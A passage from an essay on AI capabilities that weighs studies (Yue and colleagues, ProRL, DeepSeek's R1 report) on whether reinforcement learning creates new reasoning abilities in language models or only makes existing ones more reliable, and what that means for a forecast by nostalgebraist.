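It also brings back the purist's objection, since long training may create abilities as well as reveal them. Yue and colleagues tested this in "Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?" (2025). The models trained with reinforcement learning did better with one attempt per problem, but the original models solved at least as many problems when given many attempts, which suggests that training had mainly made existing abilities more reliable. In "ProRL" (2025), Liu and colleagues trained a model for longer on more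 varied tasks, and it solved some problems that the original never solved in any number of attempts.

If Yue and colleagues are right about most cases, nostalgebraist could say that models trained with reinforcement learning are not smart in any way that their base models were not. That would not make his forecast correct, because it compared future models with GPT-3 and even GPT-2. Neither of those would plausibly have passed FrontierMath, however many attempts it had.

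The enthusiasts' fourth premise has not had a clean test either, because it was about falling loss, and the recent gains needed more than that. Falling loss and the recent gains do seem to be connected. DeepSeek's researchers reported that the reinforcement learning behind R1 achieved little in early trials on models with 7 and 16 billion parameters, and worked only on much larger ones.
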